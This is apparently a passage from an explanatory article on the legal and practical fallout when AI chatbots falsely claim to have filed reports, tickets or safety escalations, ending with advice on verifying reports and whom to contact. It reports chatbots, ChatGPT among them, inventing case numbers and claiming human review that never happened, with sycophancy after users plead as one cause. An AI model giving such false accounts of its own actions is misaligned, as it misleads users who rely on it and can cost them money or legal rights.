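In December 2025, 42 state and territorial attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked for independent audits, public procedures for handling incidents, and direct notice to users who had received harmful outputs of this kind. They wanted commitments by 16 January 2026.

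If OpenAI had notified Brooks directly that the report ChatGPT described did not exist, he would have learned in a minute what took him hours of questioning. But the attorneys general were mainly concerned with delusions, suicide and harm to children. A customer waiting on a ticket that a chatbot invented isn't deluded in any ordinary sense, and a company might not count the ticket as an incident.

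Companies can legally decline the letter's requests, but it matters because the officials who sent it already enforce consumer protection laws. Most of these laws prohibit deceptive business practices in general terms, so an attorney general could, without waiting for new legislation, use one against a company whose support chatbot invents tickets.

Washington State passed one of the new laws, HB 2225, in 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. It covers companion chatbots, which can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Operators must disclose at the start and at regular intervals that the chatbot isn't human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law gives minors extra protection, including from manipulative techniques that keep them talking.

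Adam Hourican already knew that Ani was software, so a disclosure saying so wouldn't have helped him much. Those core duties don't require a chatbot to be truthful about reports, tickets or inside knowledge.

Fisk Bennett lives in Washington, but the new law won't help with a case like his because it excludes chatbots used only for customer service. He would have to rely on the state's older Consumer Protection Act, which bans deceptive practices generally and lets individuals sue for injury to their business or property. Delayed payments might count as such an injury, but weeks of frustration would not.

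The Stanford team that studied 19 users' chat logs has also made recommendations to state and federal lawmakers, the first of which is to prevent excessive sycophancy. That could reduce some false claims of reporting, particularly those made after a user pleads, but not those caused by a missing or broken tool. A rule barring companies from displaying claims of human contact that their own records don't support would address the problem more directly and be easier to enforce.

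### Complaints and legal notices that reach nobody

A customer who relies on an invented ticket can lose a legal right. In the US, for example, a cardholder who wants the full protection of the Fair Credit Billing Act must send written notice of a billing error within 60 days of the statement, to the address the card company gives for such notices. If a customer explains the error to the bank's chatbot on day 20, receives a made-up case number and waits, only to discover the truth on day 70, she has missed the deadline.

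She might argue that the bank did receive her notice. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, an electronic record can count as received even if no individual is aware of it. The record has to enter a system that the recipient has designated or uses for records of that type. A support chat that invites complaints is arguably such a system for complaints.

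The bank would reply that it designated a different address for billing disputes. It would probably have the stronger argument, since federal law is specific about the address. A customer using a general chatbot has an even weaker case. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT as a place to serve legal papers, so a user who types "this is formal notice" into it has probably not notified anyone.

A false claim of reporting may still matter in such a dispute. If the company's chatbot told the customer that her notice had gone to the right department, she can argue that the company shouldn't benefit from the missed deadline. Courts sometimes accept this kind of argument, but customers can't rely on it.

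### Should companies be liable?

The case for liability is strongest for support chatbots. The company saves money by choosing to replace staff with software, and it holds the log, which the customer can't see. It seems fair that the company should pay for an error it could easily have discovered.

American courts sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm. In an invented example, one support chat in 2,000 contains a false claim of reporting, and each false claim costs the customer $60 on average. The expected harm is 3 cents per chat. A log check that costs one cent per chat and prevents nearly all of that harm would be worth making, and a company that skipped it would look careless.

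Companies can respond that they warn users about mistakes and that no one can predict every sentence a model writes. The warning is a decent defence when a chatbot gets a historical date wrong. It is much weaker when the chatbot makes a claim about the company's own ticket system, because the company can check the claim and the customer can't. Rivers addressed a similar point in *Moffatt*, where he declined to require the customer to check one part of the company's website against another.

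A stronger objection is that liability could make support worse. A cautious company might forbid its chatbot to mention support tickets, even real ones, or withdraw the chatbot and leave customers with no support. It might also be unfair to hold a company liable for a claim that a user coaxed out of a model in order to sue. Limiting liability to losses from reasonable reliance would exclude most such cases.

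The argument is more evenly balanced for general chatbots. OpenAI can't anticipate every report a ChatGPT user may ask for, and few users lose money because of a false claim to have made one. But the false claim that the company's own safety team is reviewing the conversation is narrow and foreseeable, and OpenAI has known about it since at least 2025. That knowledge makes it harder to defend a product that still tells users this, particularly users in distress.

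### How to check a report, and whom to contact

A user who has been told that a report exists should look for evidence outside the chat, such as a confirmation email, an entry in the account's support history, or an employee who can find the case number. Questioning the chatbot further usually doesn't help. If no evidence turns up within a day or so, it is safest to assume that there is no report and to send one directly, since a duplicate ticket does little harm.

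| Situation | Whom to contact |
|---|---|
| Immediate danger | Emergency services: 911 in the US and Canada, 999 in the UK, 112 across the EU |
| Suicidal thoughts | In the US and Canada, call or text 988; elsewhere, a local crisis line or emergency services |
| A chatbot says people are watching or coming | A trusted person first, then the police directly if there is any sign of a real threat |
| A harmful or false reply | The report function in the app, and the company's support page |
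| An unanswered complaint | A consumer protection agency, such as the FTC or a state attorney general in the US, or a small claims court |
| A formal or legal notice | The postal or email address in the company's terms, with proof of delivery |

The message to the company should describe the original problem, give the date and any case number, quote the chatbot's claim and ask whether a ticket exists. Otherwise a hurried employee may answer only the part about the chatbot. Users may also want to save screenshots and export the conversation before they close the account or delete anything.

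If support doesn't answer, people in some places have a legal right to request the personal data a company holds about them. Companies normally have one month to respond under European data protection law, and larger businesses normally have 45 days under California's privacy law. Users can ask specifically for support tickets, safety flags and notes from any human review. The company may withhold some of this, for example to protect its security methods, but it should normally include any support ticket in the user's name.
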